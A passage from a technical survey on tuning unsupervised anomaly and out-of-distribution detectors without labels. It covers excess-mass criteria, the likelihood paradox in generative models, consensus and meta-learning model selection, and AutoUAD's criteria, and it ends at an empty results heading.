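Goix reports these figures, but his table of individual scores shows slightly fewer agreements with AUROC on clean data, 26 plus one tie for EM, and 26 for MV.

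On clean data, all six cases in which EM contradicted both labelled measures came from the wilt and shuttle datasets. Wilt, the dataset of diseased trees, has only five features, so Goix used all of them and high dimension can't explain the error. More likely, the diseased trees lie too close to the healthy ones. On shuttle, all three algorithms had an AUROC of at least 0.992, so their order hardly matters. But the area under the MV curve differed by a factor of 100,000, from 20 for the one-class SVM to 2 million for the local outlier factor, which was the best detector of the three.

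### What the benchmark supports

Agreement of around 80% is useful, since chance would give 50%. The evidence for high dimension is more limited, because only three of the datasets have more than 30 features. EM agreed with AUROC in eight of the nine comparisons on those three, but the comparisons within a dataset are not independent.

Goix also compared three very different algorithms, whereas tuning usually means comparing settings of one. Detectors with neighbouring values of k may differ much less than a forest and an SVM do, and the benchmark doesn't show whether the criteria can rank such similar detectors.

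Retraining on each group creates a further problem for tuning, because the engineer never scores the detector that will be deployed. Goix acknowledges that the average may not correspond to any score on the full set of features. Settings can also transfer badly. With five independent features of variance 1, the median heuristic gives a kernel scale of about 2.1. With 768 such features, that scale would give a typical pair of points a similarity of about 10⁻⁷⁷. An engineer could instead transfer a rule, such as a multiple of the median distance, but would have to assume that the best multiple is the same in 5 dimensions as in 768.

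Fifty groups also miss most feature pairs when a dataset has many features. On the heart-rhythm data, which has 164 features, they would leave out about a fifth of the features and include only about 4% of the pairs. With 768 features, it would take about 30,000 groups for each pair to appear once on average.

Groups of five features cannot reveal a dependence that appears only among more than five features, however many groups are used. Suppose six features each follow N(0,1), and in-distribution inputs always have an even number of negative values while OOD inputs always have an odd number. Any five of the features are independent N(0,1) in both cases. A detector that has learned the rule and one that ignores it would look the same in every group of five, although only the first can detect the shift.

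One advantage of using groups of a fixed size is that an engineer can compare Goix's average with and without a new feature in the pool, since the average always refers to five dimensions. Ordinary MV curves can't show whether an eleventh feature helps, because volumes in 10 and 11 dimensions have different units.

### Why a better density model is not enough

An engineer could avoid sampling volumes by fitting a density model and choosing the settings that give held-out normal data the highest likelihood. Deep generative models make this possible for images. For example, a normalizing flow turns an image into Gaussian noise through invertible steps. It computes the image's density from the density of the noise and how much the steps stretch or compress space.

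In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 colour values in an image, this gap makes a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times as dense as a typical CIFAR-10 image. Images of one uniform colour were denser still, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

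Two other families of generative models failed in the same way. Averaging five flows did not fix the problem, and stopping training early would not have helped, since the house numbers had the higher density throughout training. But a flow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density, so the problem depends on which dataset is treated as normal.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of the data. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less, so they lie inside the region the photographs occupy. Detector A shows the same effect with a perfect density. If the OOD inputs have 10% less variance than the normal ones, A's AUROC is 0.483 with one feature and 0.07 with 768.

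Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), describe the gap in terms of entropy. If P is the normal distribution, Q the OOD distribution and p the model's density, then

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and KL measures how far a distribution is from the model. The left-hand side should be positive. With a perfect model, KL(P‖p) is zero, and the sign is wrong whenever Q's entropy falls short of P's by more than KL(Q‖p). In the example with 10% less variance, each feature contributes 0.003 − 0.053 = −0.05, which adds up to −38 over 768 features. Kim and colleagues prove a general version for independent features. When the entropy gap exceeds the KL term, their lower bound on the left-hand side falls linearly with the number of features.

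Zhang and colleagues instead blame errors in the fitted models. Even if they are right, likelihood is no safer as a tuning criterion, because held-out normal images reveal little about the model's errors on house numbers. And if the true density is at fault, a model that fits it better will still fail. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives some direct evidence against tuning by likelihood. Among flows of different sizes trained on celebrity faces, those with a higher likelihood on faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

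### Corrections to the likelihood

Researchers have proposed several corrections, each based on a different explanation. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as unusually low. In 768 dimensions, N(0,1) features have their highest density at the centre, but nearly all inputs lie about 28 units away from it, so an input near the centre is suspicious. In the example with 10% less variance, scoring each input by the absolute difference between its squared distance from the centre and the usual value of 768 raises the AUROC from 0.07 to about 0.86.

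*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that simple images get the highest likelihoods and corrects for this with an estimate of each image's complexity, such as its compressed size. Other methods divide the likelihood by that of a background model. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes others that add an estimate of the local intrinsic dimension. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) attributes part of the problem to the model's prior, the simple distribution from which it generates data.

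Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, compared the main corrections using the same type of flow on ten pairs of datasets. These are the AUROCs for four of the pairs, with the normal dataset named first. CelebA contains celebrity faces, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothes.

| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CelebA / CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST / MNIST | MNIST / FashionMNIST |
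|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Complexity | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Typicality of the likelihood | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| Mixture model of several statistics | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| SPEM | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Similarity alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Every older correction helps with house numbers but does badly on at least one other pair, so choosing among them without examples of the shift is the same tuning problem as before.

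Kim and Yoon's own method, SPEM, adds noise to an image before computing its likelihood, and it adds more noise the less the image resembles any reference image. A network trained on ImageNet measures the resemblance. Without any density model, that similarity did at least as well as SPEM on nine of the ten pairs. When Kim and Yoon discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise, the results barely changed. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the pretrained network.

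In a simulation, Kim and Yoon added the likelihood to an artificially weakened similarity, which raised the AUROC from 0.76 to between 0.78 and 0.82. But they used a flow trained on house numbers, for which likelihood already works well, and they do not claim that SPEM beats similarity. SPEM also has a noise level to set, which they suggest adjusting if the engineer can guess whether the shift will have higher or lower entropy than the normal data.

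*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that the earlier corrections reduce a model's output to one or a few numbers. It instead keeps the likelihoods from every node of a layered model, though it uses them to test whole batches of inputs.

### What the practical remedies assume

The simplest remedy is to project the data onto fewer dimensions, which assumes that the shift remains visible in those dimensions. Kim and colleagues reduced images to between 30 and 1,024 independent components before fitting a flow. With CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, as the normal data and house numbers as OOD, going from 1,024 components to 30 raised the AUROC from 0.08 to 0.35, which is still worse than chance. With the datasets swapped, the same reduction lowered the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.86.

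Choosing principal components to suit one shift can make other shifts harder to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tests this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from a fitted Gaussian, in standard deviations along each direction. Keeping 32 components, computed from ImageNet and one OOD dataset combined, improved detection of that dataset but made textures and iNaturalist photographs harder to detect.

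Data that start with few features seem easier. Kim and colleagues fitted a simple flow to 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 features. Its mean AUROC was 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods they compared, and it fell below 0.5 on only one dataset. However, they chose each method's settings by its mean AUROC over the same datasets, so the result doesn't show how well the flow would do if tuned without labels.

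An engineer can also replace the raw inputs with features from a trained network, but this assumes that the network has learned whatever distinguishes the shift. On embeddings of ten image and text collections, the flow beat all the other deep methods on nine. Its AUROC was 0.953 for CIFAR-10 but only 0.501 for film reviews. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* shows how the assumption can fail. Training a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks did not require it to separate cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance on its features detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Larger networks trained on more data reduced such overlap between features, but slowly.

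Covariance shrinkage keeps all the features but changes how much each direction counts. With 500 reference points and 768 features, the estimated covariance matrix S has no variance in at least 269 directions, so the Mahalanobis distance is undefined. Shrinkage replaces S with (1 − λ)S + λI, which gives every direction some variance. It assumes that directions in which normal data hardly vary are less informative than S suggests. In a direction with variance 0.01, a deviation of 0.5 adds 25 to the squared distance without shrinkage, but only 0.5 at λ = 0.5. The detector will then probably miss a fault that appears only in that direction.

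Likelihood can be a poor way to choose λ. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a test on ImageNet features that moved the covariance step by step towards the identity matrix. Each step made the model fit normal data worse but detect OOD images better, so choosing the best fit would have given the worst detector in the series.

Finally, an engineer can draw reference points near the data instead of uniformly from a box. Enough of them then land close to the boundary to compare detectors, but the engineer has to choose how near to draw them, and the same setting can look useless at one distance and almost perfect at another. Suppose the engineer adds independent Gaussian noise to inputs with 768 N(0,1) features. Detector A separates the noisy copies from normal inputs with an AUROC of about 0.55 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.999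 when the standard deviation is 0.5.

The points also have to differ from normal data in the right direction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports training a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a separate OOD class. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as OOD, since they resemble those examples, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like the normal classes.

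## Ranking 297 detectors without labels, and borrowing labels from past datasets

Goix's benchmark compared three algorithms with one setting each, but an engineer may have hundreds of candidates, each an algorithm with particular settings. In *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested whether they could pick a good detector from 297 candidates using scores computed without labels. They ran the test on 39 labelled datasets and used the labels only to grade the choices. The journal version, *The Need for Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (2023), reports the same main results in more detail.

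The pool contains 81 isolation forests, 94 candidates from two histogram-based algorithms, 36 each from the nearest-neighbour detector, the local outlier factor and the one-class SVM, and 14 others. The datasets have 129 to 49,534 points, and 0.2% to 46% of the points are outliers. The task is transductive, meaning the outliers are already in the data.

### Scoring one candidate at a time

IREOS, which Marques and colleagues introduced in 2015, rests on the assumption that a genuine outlier is easy to separate from the other points. The method trains a support vector machine to separate each point from all the rest and records how well this works as a number p. It then converts the candidate's anomaly scores into weights w, with those of ordinary points pushed towards zero, and computes

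Σ wⱼpⱼ / Σ wⱼ

The IREOS score is the average of this ratio over several kernel scales. A candidate does well if it gives its highest anomaly scores to the points that are easiest to separate.

In this example, the five points are again 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, with p equal to 0.9 for the 10 and 0.2 for each of the others. A candidate that gives the 10 a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each has a ratio of 0.76. The ratio falls to 0.235 if the candidate instead gives the 2 a weight of 0.8 and the others, including the 10, 0.05 each.

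Outliers that form a tight group are hard to separate one at a time, so IREOS has a setting for the maximum size of a group that should still count as anomalous. Ma and colleagues set it to 10. The method is also slow because it needs a classifier for every point, and it took more than 16 days on the largest dataset.

Cluster-quality measures use only the anomaly scores. They split the points into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and rate a detector higher when the groups are compact and far apart. The Xie–Beni index, one such measure, adds up the squared distance of each score from the centre of its group, then divides the total by the number of points times the squared distance between the two centres. Lower values are better.

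With k = 1, the nearest-neighbour detector gives the five points scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7. If the point at 10 is the only outlier, the index is zero. With k = 2, the scores are 2, 1, 1, 2 and 8, and the index is 0.005, so k = 1 looks slightly better. But a detector that gave one randomly chosen point a score of 1 and the others 0 would also have an index of zero. Ma and colleagues point out this weakness, which IREOS avoids by using the inputs as well as the scores.

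They also tested the areas under the excess-mass and mass-volume curves, but 19 of the 39 datasets have more than 20 features, and their 100,000 random points are probably too few to estimate volumes in that many dimensions.

### Scoring candidates by agreement

Ma and colleagues adapted four more methods that compare the candidates with one another. These methods are based on the idea that good detectors produce similar rankings because they find the same outliers, while bad ones make different mistakes.

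ModelCentrality averages the similarity between each candidate's ranking and those of all the others, and selects the candidate with the highest average. UDR compares a candidate only with other settings of the same algorithm, so it selects for stability across settings. Ma and colleagues doubt that this suits outlier detection, since even good algorithms can be sensitive to their settings.

The other two methods work in rounds. HITS, originally a way to rank web pages, scores both points and candidates. A point scores higher if high-scoring candidates rank it as unusual, and a candidate scores higher if it ranks high-scoring points as unusual. The ensemble method averages the candidates' rankings into a provisional ranking, keeps a subset of candidates that agree with it, and recomputes it from that subset. It then selects the candidate whose ranking is closest to the final one.

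### Results on the 39 datasets

The main measure was average precision (AP), the area under the precision-recall curve. A detector that ranked points at random would have a mean AP of about 0.13 on these datasets. The p-values below come from one-sided Wilcoxon tests, which compare a method's AP with a baseline's across the datasets. A value below 0.05 means the method did significantly better than the baseline, and a value above 0.95 means it did significantly worse.

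| Selection method | Mean AP | p-value against random choice | p-value against isolation forest | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 0.342 | – | 1.000 | 0.704 |
| Isolation forest, random settings | 0.399 | below 0.001 | – | 0.763 |
| Xie–Beni index | 0.354 | 0.500 | 0.981 | 0.690 |
| Excess mass | 0.322 | 0.539 | 0.979 | 0.682 |
| IREOS | 0.335 | 0.303 | 0.908 | 0.730 |
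| UDR | 0.384 | 0.004 | 0.825 | 0.769 |
| ModelCentrality | 0.404 | below 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.771 |
| HITS | 0.397 | below 0.001 | 0.494 | 0.762 |
| Ensemble | 0.371 | 0.002 | 0.730 | 0.749 |

(The UDR and ModelCentrality rows use a similarity measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking.)

None of the methods that score one candidate at a time picked detectors with significantly higher AP than a random choice. The Xie–Beni index failed even though Ma and colleagues gave it the true number of outliers, which an analyst would not know. On AUROC, however, IREOS beat a random choice (p = 0.006).

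All the consensus methods beat a random choice, but none had a significantly higher AP than the isolation forest. The figure for this baseline is the average over all 81 isolation forest settings in the pool, although the journal version sometimes calls it the isolation forest with default settings. ModelCentrality's AUROC was higher than the forest's by less than 0.01, with a p-value of 0.034, which is weak evidence given so many comparisons.

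Ma and colleagues conclude that none of the methods would be useful in practice. An engineer would have to train a large pool of candidates just to match a single isolation forest, which is quick to train. But the forest isn't a good choice everywhere. On 28 of the 39 datasets, at least one other algorithm had a higher AP when averaged over its settings, and overall the forest did only about as well as the 84th-best candidate for each dataset.

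The study selects the algorithm and its settings together, so it can't show whether these scores would help an engineer choose k for a nearest-neighbour detector. A random choice from this pool is also easy to beat, because a method could do so just by avoiding the one-class SVMs, most of which used kernels other than the Gaussian and which had a mean AP of only 0.246.

In *Fast Unsupervised Deep Outlier Model Selection with Hypernetworks*, Ding, Zhao and Akoglu (2024) compared ways of choosing settings for a single algorithm, the autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds an input and uses the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. On a scale where 0 is the best setting and 1 the worst, ModelCentrality's choices had an average rank of 0.564, compared with 0.560 for random choices. Consensus may therefore help mainly in avoiding weak algorithms, though one comparison can't establish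 this.

### When most candidates are wrong in the same way

Consensus fails when many candidates make the same mistake. In the earlier example of payments that contain twenty nearly identical frauds, an analyst runs the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, and compares the twenty highest-scoring payments from each run.

The first three settings miss the frauds because k is below 20. Suppose all three put the same twenty unusual but honest payments at the top, while k = 20 and k = 25 put the frauds there. If similarity is the share of the top twenty that two detectors have in common, the averages are:

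| k | Similarity to the other four | Average | Frauds in the top twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10 or 15 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20 or 25 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 20 |

ModelCentrality selects one of the three detectors that catch no fraud.

More rounds would make the error worse. In a simple version of HITS, each detector votes for its top twenty payments, so the honest payments start with three votes each and the frauds with two. The three wrong detectors then get more weight, because the payments they flagged have more votes. Weighting the votes this way raises the ratio of honest-payment votes to fraud votes from 1.5 to 2.25, and another round raises it to 3.4.

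The result also depends on which settings the analyst tried. If the list also included k = 30 and k = 35, four detectors would find the frauds, each with an average similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.33 for the other three. ModelCentrality would then choose correctly, even though the payments haven't changed.

The pool of 297 detectors has a similar imbalance, since more than a quarter are isolation forests. If these produce similar rankings, the most central candidate is likely to resemble an isolation forest. This could explain why consensus did about as well as the forest and no better.

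### Predicting performance from past datasets

Some of the same researchers took a different approach, which uses labels from older datasets to choose a detector for a new one. Zhao, Rossi and Akoglu, in *Automatic Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (2021), call their method MetaOD. It works in five steps:

1. Run 302 candidates on a collection of labelled datasets and record the AP of each. The results form a performance matrix, with a row for each dataset and a column for each candidate.
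2. Describe each dataset with features that need no labels. Some are ordinary statistics, such as variance and skewness. Others come from running four fast detectors, such as how unbalanced the trees of an isolation forest are and how large the biggest gap between sorted anomaly scores is.
3. Find a short list of numbers for each dataset and for each candidate, so that the product of the two lists ranks the candidates on each dataset as the performance matrix does.
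4. Train a random forest to predict a dataset's list from its features.
5. For a new dataset, compute the features, predict the list, multiply it by the list of every candidate, and choose the candidate with the highest result.

Suppose the lists have two numbers each and the new dataset's predicted list is (0.8, 0.1). A candidate with the list (0.5, 0.2) then has a predicted performance of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42. A candidate with (0.1, 0.9) has 0.17, so MetaOD chooses the first.

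Only the top choice matters in the end, so the lists in step 3 are fitted to maximise a sum in which high places count more:

Σ (2^P − 1) / log₂(1 + predicted rank)

where P is the candidate's true AP. A candidate in first place counts in full, and one in third place counts half. Ranks change in jumps, which gradient methods can't handle, so Zhao and colleagues replace them with a smooth approximation.

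MetaOD takes less than a second to choose a candidate on most datasets because it doesn't have to train the 302 candidates on the new data. IREOS and the consensus methods need the output of every candidate they compare.

Zhao and colleagues tested how much MetaOD depends on having similar datasets in its collection. The first test used 100 datasets, five related ones drawn from each of 20 sources. When MetaOD chose a detector for one dataset, the collection contained the other four from the same source. The detectors it chose had a mean AP of 0.204, compared with 0.154 for the isolation forest, and were not significantly worse than the fourth-best candidate for each dataset.

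The second test used 62 datasets from three public libraries, treating each in turn as the new dataset. MetaOD's mean AP was 0.338, compared with 0.320 for the isolation forest and 0.258 for a random choice. Its lead over the isolation forest was no longer significant (p = 0.11), and its choices were now comparable to the 58th-best candidate. A simpler method, which copies the best candidate from the most similar past dataset, did well in the first test but fell behind the isolation forest in the second, with a mean AP of 0.270.

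### Tuning one algorithm

MetaOD can choose only from a fixed list. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* describes HPOD, which tunes a single algorithm and can try values between those tested on past datasets. HPOD trains a model on the labelled datasets to predict a setting's AP from the setting, the dataset's features, and consensus scores like those in the study by Ma and colleagues. The consensus scores are unreliable on their own, but the model can learn from the labels how much weight to give them.

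Computing consensus scores requires fitting the detector, so HPOD has to limit how many settings it tries. It starts with settings that worked on the most similar past dataset. A second model, which requires less compute, then estimates the performance of many untried settings and how uncertain each estimate is. HPOD fits the detector with the setting that has the largest expected improvement, predicts its AP with the first model, and repeats.

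On a dataset of fetal heart recordings, HPOD's first choice for the local outlier factor used 23 neighbours and had an AP of 0.287. After 30 rounds, it chose 73 neighbours and a different distance measure, which raised the AP to 0.357. The best of the 200 candidate settings had an AP of 0.361.

Over 39 datasets, HPOD improved on the default settings by 58% for the local outlier factor and 66% for the isolation forest. These percentages are relative gains in the chosen setting's rank among the alternatives, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.79 would be a 58% improvement even if the AP barely changed. For the local outlier factor, HPOD was not significantly better (p = 0.06) than averaging the anomaly scores from many random settings, which needs no labelled past data.

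The test may also make transfer look easier than it is. HPOD learned from 38 datasets and chose settings for the remaining one, but the list includes the Pima dataset twice, with the same number of points, number of features and share of outliers. When one copy was the remaining dataset, the other was among the 38 used for training.

Ding and colleagues developed HyPer, a faster method for neural networks. Training a separate network for every setting is slow, so they train a single larger network, called a hypernetwork, that takes settings as input and outputs a detector's weights. The settings can include the number and width of the detector's layers. A second model, trained on labelled past datasets, predicts the detector's performance from its settings, its anomaly scores and a description of the data. HyPer repeatedly trains the hypernetwork on settings close to the current best, then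 moves to the nearby setting with the best predicted performance.

They tested HyPer with autoencoders on about 35 tabular datasets. On the scale where 0 is the best setting, its average rank was 0.295, compared with 0.392 for MetaOD and 0.595 for the default settings of a popular software library. HyPer took an average of 14 minutes to tune a detector for a new dataset, compared with 59 minutes for the most accurate earlier method.

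### Choosing a detector for an image classifier

*MetaOOD* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to OOD detectors for image classifiers. Its tasks are inductive, and each test set mixes normal and OOD images. It chooses among eleven detectors, including the nearest-neighbour detector, the Mahalanobis distance and one that uses the classifier's highest class probability. It does not tune each detector's settings.

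MetaOOD takes its features from text. A language model converts a short description of each dataset and each detector into a list of numbers. The description of CIFAR-10, for example, names its ten kinds of object and gives the size of its images. A regression model then predicts a detector's performance from the two lists of numbers.

Qin and colleagues trained the regression model with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and several other image collections as OOD data. They tested it on 24 pairs in which the normal images came from CIFAR-100, ImageNet or FashionMNIST. The detectors MetaOOD chose had significantly higher AUROCs than those chosen by each of the eleven alternatives (p ≤ 0.036). One alternative was a version of MetaOOD that used conventional image statistics instead of text, and another always picked the detector with the best average performance on the training pairs.

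GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model given only the descriptions, chose the detector Openmax for every task and came third. A single well-chosen detector can therefore compete with most of the methods that choose a different one for each task.

Three features of the experiment make the result less general than a reader might infer from the p-values. The 24 pairs share only three normal datasets, so they are not independent. Qin and colleagues state that no test dataset appeared in training, but they list CIFAR-100 and a collection of textures in both groups. Most importantly, MetaOOD uses descriptions of the test data as well as the normal data, so an engineer who doesn't know what the shift will look like would have to guess at a description before MetaOOD could choose a detector.

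### Better default settings

Labels from past datasets can also help choose one good setting for each algorithm to use on new datasets. In *Evaluating Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, Klüttermann, Gupta and Müller tuned 13 algorithms to maximise their average AUROC over 498 labelled datasets. They made these datasets from public classification data by treating one group as normal and another as anomalous. They then fixed the settings and compared them with the usual defaults on 121 other datasets.

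They tuned each algorithm twice, once on all 498 datasets and once on the 170 smallest, which gave 26 sets of tuned settings. Of these, 14 were significantly better than the defaults, and another six were better by a margin that was not significant. These are the average AUROCs for three of the algorithms:

| Algorithm | Default | Tuned on 170 datasets | Tuned on 498 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour detector | 0.797 | 0.805 | 0.806 |
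| Local outlier factor | 0.798 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| Cluster-based detector | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.791 |

Tuning reduced the nearest-neighbour detector's k from 5 to 1 both times. Klüttermann and colleagues note that this agrees with theory for clean reference data. The resulting AUROC of 0.806 was the highest in the study. Tuning raised the cluster-based detector's number of clusters from 8 to 87 or 99. With that many clusters, the distance to the nearest one starts to resemble a nearest-neighbour distance.

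The improvements are modest, but they take no extra work from the user, since the tuned settings replace the defaults and require no predictions or additional fitting. However, these settings can't adapt to an unusual dataset, and they reflect the anomalies used for tuning. Klüttermann and colleagues kept a dataset only if a simple isolation forest had an AUROC of at least 0.55 on it. This filter removes datasets with no detectable signal, but it also removes anomalies that an isolation forest scores as normal, which may include readings like those of the stuck sensor.

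### What past labels assume about the next shift

All these methods still depend on labels. MetaOD could choose a detector for one of the 62 datasets only because people had labelled the outliers in the other 61. But that labelling has to be done only once, and the new dataset needs no labels. For example, a hospital with years of reviewed scans could tune a detector for a new scanner before anyone has seen it fail.

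The more serious problem is that the next shift may not resemble any past ones. Suppose a company has records of 100 boiler faults, and the pressure rose in 99 of them and fell in one. If normal readings follow N(0,1) and faults move the mean to 3 or −3, detector B has an average AUROC of 0.973 over these records, compared with 0.967 for detector A. The company would choose B and then miss almost every fault in which the pressure falls.

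Better dataset features would not prevent this if they come only from clean reference data, because those data look the same whichever kind of fault follows. In MetaOD's experiments, the new dataset already contained its outliers, so the features could reflect them even without labels. MetaOD's results may therefore not carry over to an engineer who has to choose a detector before deployment.

The clearest evidence on transfer comes from Ding and colleagues, who also tuned image detectors with HyPer. They trained its performance model on handwritten digits from MNIST, with one digit as the normal class and another as the outlier. On eight tasks with digits left out of training, HyPer beat a random choice of settings every time and raised the average AUROC from 0.724 to 0.823.

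They then used the same performance model to tune detectors for FashionMNIST's pictures of clothes. HyPer beat a random choice on only two of five tasks, and the average AUROC was practically unchanged, at 0.845 against 0.842. For detecting bags among sneakers, the AUROC fell from 0.946 to 0.903. An engineer whose data differ this much from the labelled collection may do better to create artificial anomalies from the new data, as Dai and Fan do in *AutoUAD*.

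## Tuning against artificial anomalies

An engineer without labelled shifts can make artificial anomalies from the reference data and tune a detector to distinguish them from that data. Tax and Duin did this with uniformly distributed points, but when there are many features, almost all such points land far from the data, where even a poor detector flags them. Newer methods stay closer to the data by drawing noise with the same spread as the reference data or recombining parts of normal inputs. The engineer then has to assume that a detector tuned to separate these points from normal inputs will also catch the real shift.

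### Criteria that need only the reference data

Dai and Fan's AutoUAD offers three criteria for choosing settings, and only the third uses artificial anomalies. The first two use the most unusual reference points in place of anomalies. Both are based on the assumption that a good detector gives most of the data low scores and a small minority much higher ones.

The relative top-median (RTM) compares the highest 5% of the scores with the median:

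RTM = (mean of the top 5% − median) / median

A higher value counts as better. The 5% is a rule of thumb. RTM can be high even if the scores rise evenly with no gap anywhere, so the second criterion, the expected anomaly gap (EAG), looks for a gap. For a cut-off ξ, let w₀, μ₀ and σ₀² be the share, mean and variance of the scores below it, and let w₁, μ₁ and σ₁² be the same for the scores above it. The gap at ξ is

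AG(ξ) = w₀w₁(μ₁ − μ₀)² / (w₀σ₀² + w₁σ₁²)

which is the variance between the two groups divided by the variance within them. EAG averages AG(ξ) over the cut-offs in the top 20% of the scores. This range comes from the assumption that at most a fifth of the reference points resemble real anomalies.

Both criteria can favour the wrong k, as the five reference points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 show. The nearest-neighbour detector scores them 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7 with k = 1, and 2, 1, 1, 2 and 8 with k = 2. If the top group is the single highest score, RTM is 6 for k = 1 and 3 for k = 2. EAG is also higher for k = 1, because the four low scores are identical. But if a faulty sensor produced the 10, k = 2 is the better setting, since with k = 1 a new reading of 10.5 scores only 0.5. The criteria don't detect this problem because the 10 isn't counted as its own neighbour during tuning, but is counted as a neighbour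 of later readings.

The size of the top group is another hyperparameter. When Dai and Fan varied it on 37 datasets, changing it from 5% to 3% changed RTM's results considerably for one of the two detectors they tried. In *Cross-Machine Anomaly Detection Leveraging Pretrained Time-series Model*, Li, Sano and colleagues (2026) used EAG to tune four detectors for conveyor machines, but with the top 10% of the scores instead of 20%. Labelled faults from other machines were available, but they left these out of the tuning to avoid fitting the detectors to known kinds of failure. They did not compare the chosen settings with defaults, so their work shows only that EAG is practical.

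### Normalized pseudo discrepancy

The third criterion, normalized pseudo discrepancy (NPD), has four steps:

1. Split the reference data at random, with 70% for training and 30% held out.
2. Fit the detector on the training part.
3. Draw as many artificial points as there are held-out points. They come from a Gaussian that has the training part's mean and variance in each feature but no correlation between features.
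4. Score both sets and compute

NPD = (mean artificial score − mean held-out score)² / (2 × (variance of artificial scores + variance of held-out scores))

Dai and Fan standardise the features first, so the noise is isotropic, spreading equally in every direction. They choose Gaussian noise because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance, and they take high entropy as a sign of diversity.

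The noise has the same mean and spread as the data in every feature, so it can differ only in the shape of each feature's distribution and in how the features depend on one another. If the reference data follow N(0,1), the noise does too, and NPD is zero for both detector A and detector B apart from sampling error. Dai and Fan acknowledge this case, but argue that detection is then easy without tuning because the distribution is known. It is not easy even then, because the choice between A and B depends on the direction of the shift.

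With more features, NPD relies on the shift breaking the usual relations between them. Suppose two pressure sensors on one boiler each follow N(0,1), with a correlation of 0.9. Detector C scores a pair of readings (x, y) by |x − y|, and detector D by |x + y|.

| | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| NPD | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| AUROC if one reading rises by 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| AUROC if both readings rise by 3 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

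C has a much higher NPD and is the right choice if a sensor fails. But if the pressure itself rises, both readings rise together and C does not detect the change.

NPD also doesn't depend on the direction of the difference, because it squares the gap between the means. Detector D gives the noise lower scores on average than the normal data (1.13 against 1.56) and still has a positive NPD. A detector that scored by −|x − y| would have the same NPD as C, although it would rank almost every failed sensor as more normal than a working one. An engineer can avoid this by rejecting any setting for which the artificial points score lower on average than the normal data.

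### What the theorems say about NPD

Dai and Fan prove that multiplying every score by a constant or adding a constant to every score does not change NPD. They also prove an upper bound on NPD based on the gaps between normal and anomalous scores. A high NPD therefore implies a large gap for the anomalies among the artificial and held-out points, but not for future anomalies.

Another theorem bounds the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate on future data, and the bound falls as NPD rises. Dai and Fan assume that the reference data are clean, that half of them are held out, that the artificial points score higher on average, that scores are non-negative, and that the threshold c is positive. The bound also has terms for the detector's complexity and the sample size, plus √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence of the artificial anomalies from the real ones.

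The method needs a detector's miss rates on artificial and real anomalies to be close, and the last term limits how much they can differ. The term reaches 1 when the KL divergence is 2. Miss rates can't differ by more than 1, so the term gives no information beyond that point. For example, if the artificial points follow N(0,1) and the real anomalies follow N(3,1), the KL divergence is 4.5.

The theorem has a more basic problem, which is that its bound never falls below 1. If m is the mean artificial score, M the highest artificial score and v the mean held-out score, the terms that depend on the scores add up to at least

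1.2 − 0.2m/M + v/c

Since m cannot exceed M and v is not negative, this sum is at least 1. A detector that flags every input achieves 1, with a false-positive rate of 1 and a miss rate of 0. The theorem therefore can't show that any detector is better than one that flags everything, and the case for NPD depends on the experiments.

### Results on 38 datasets

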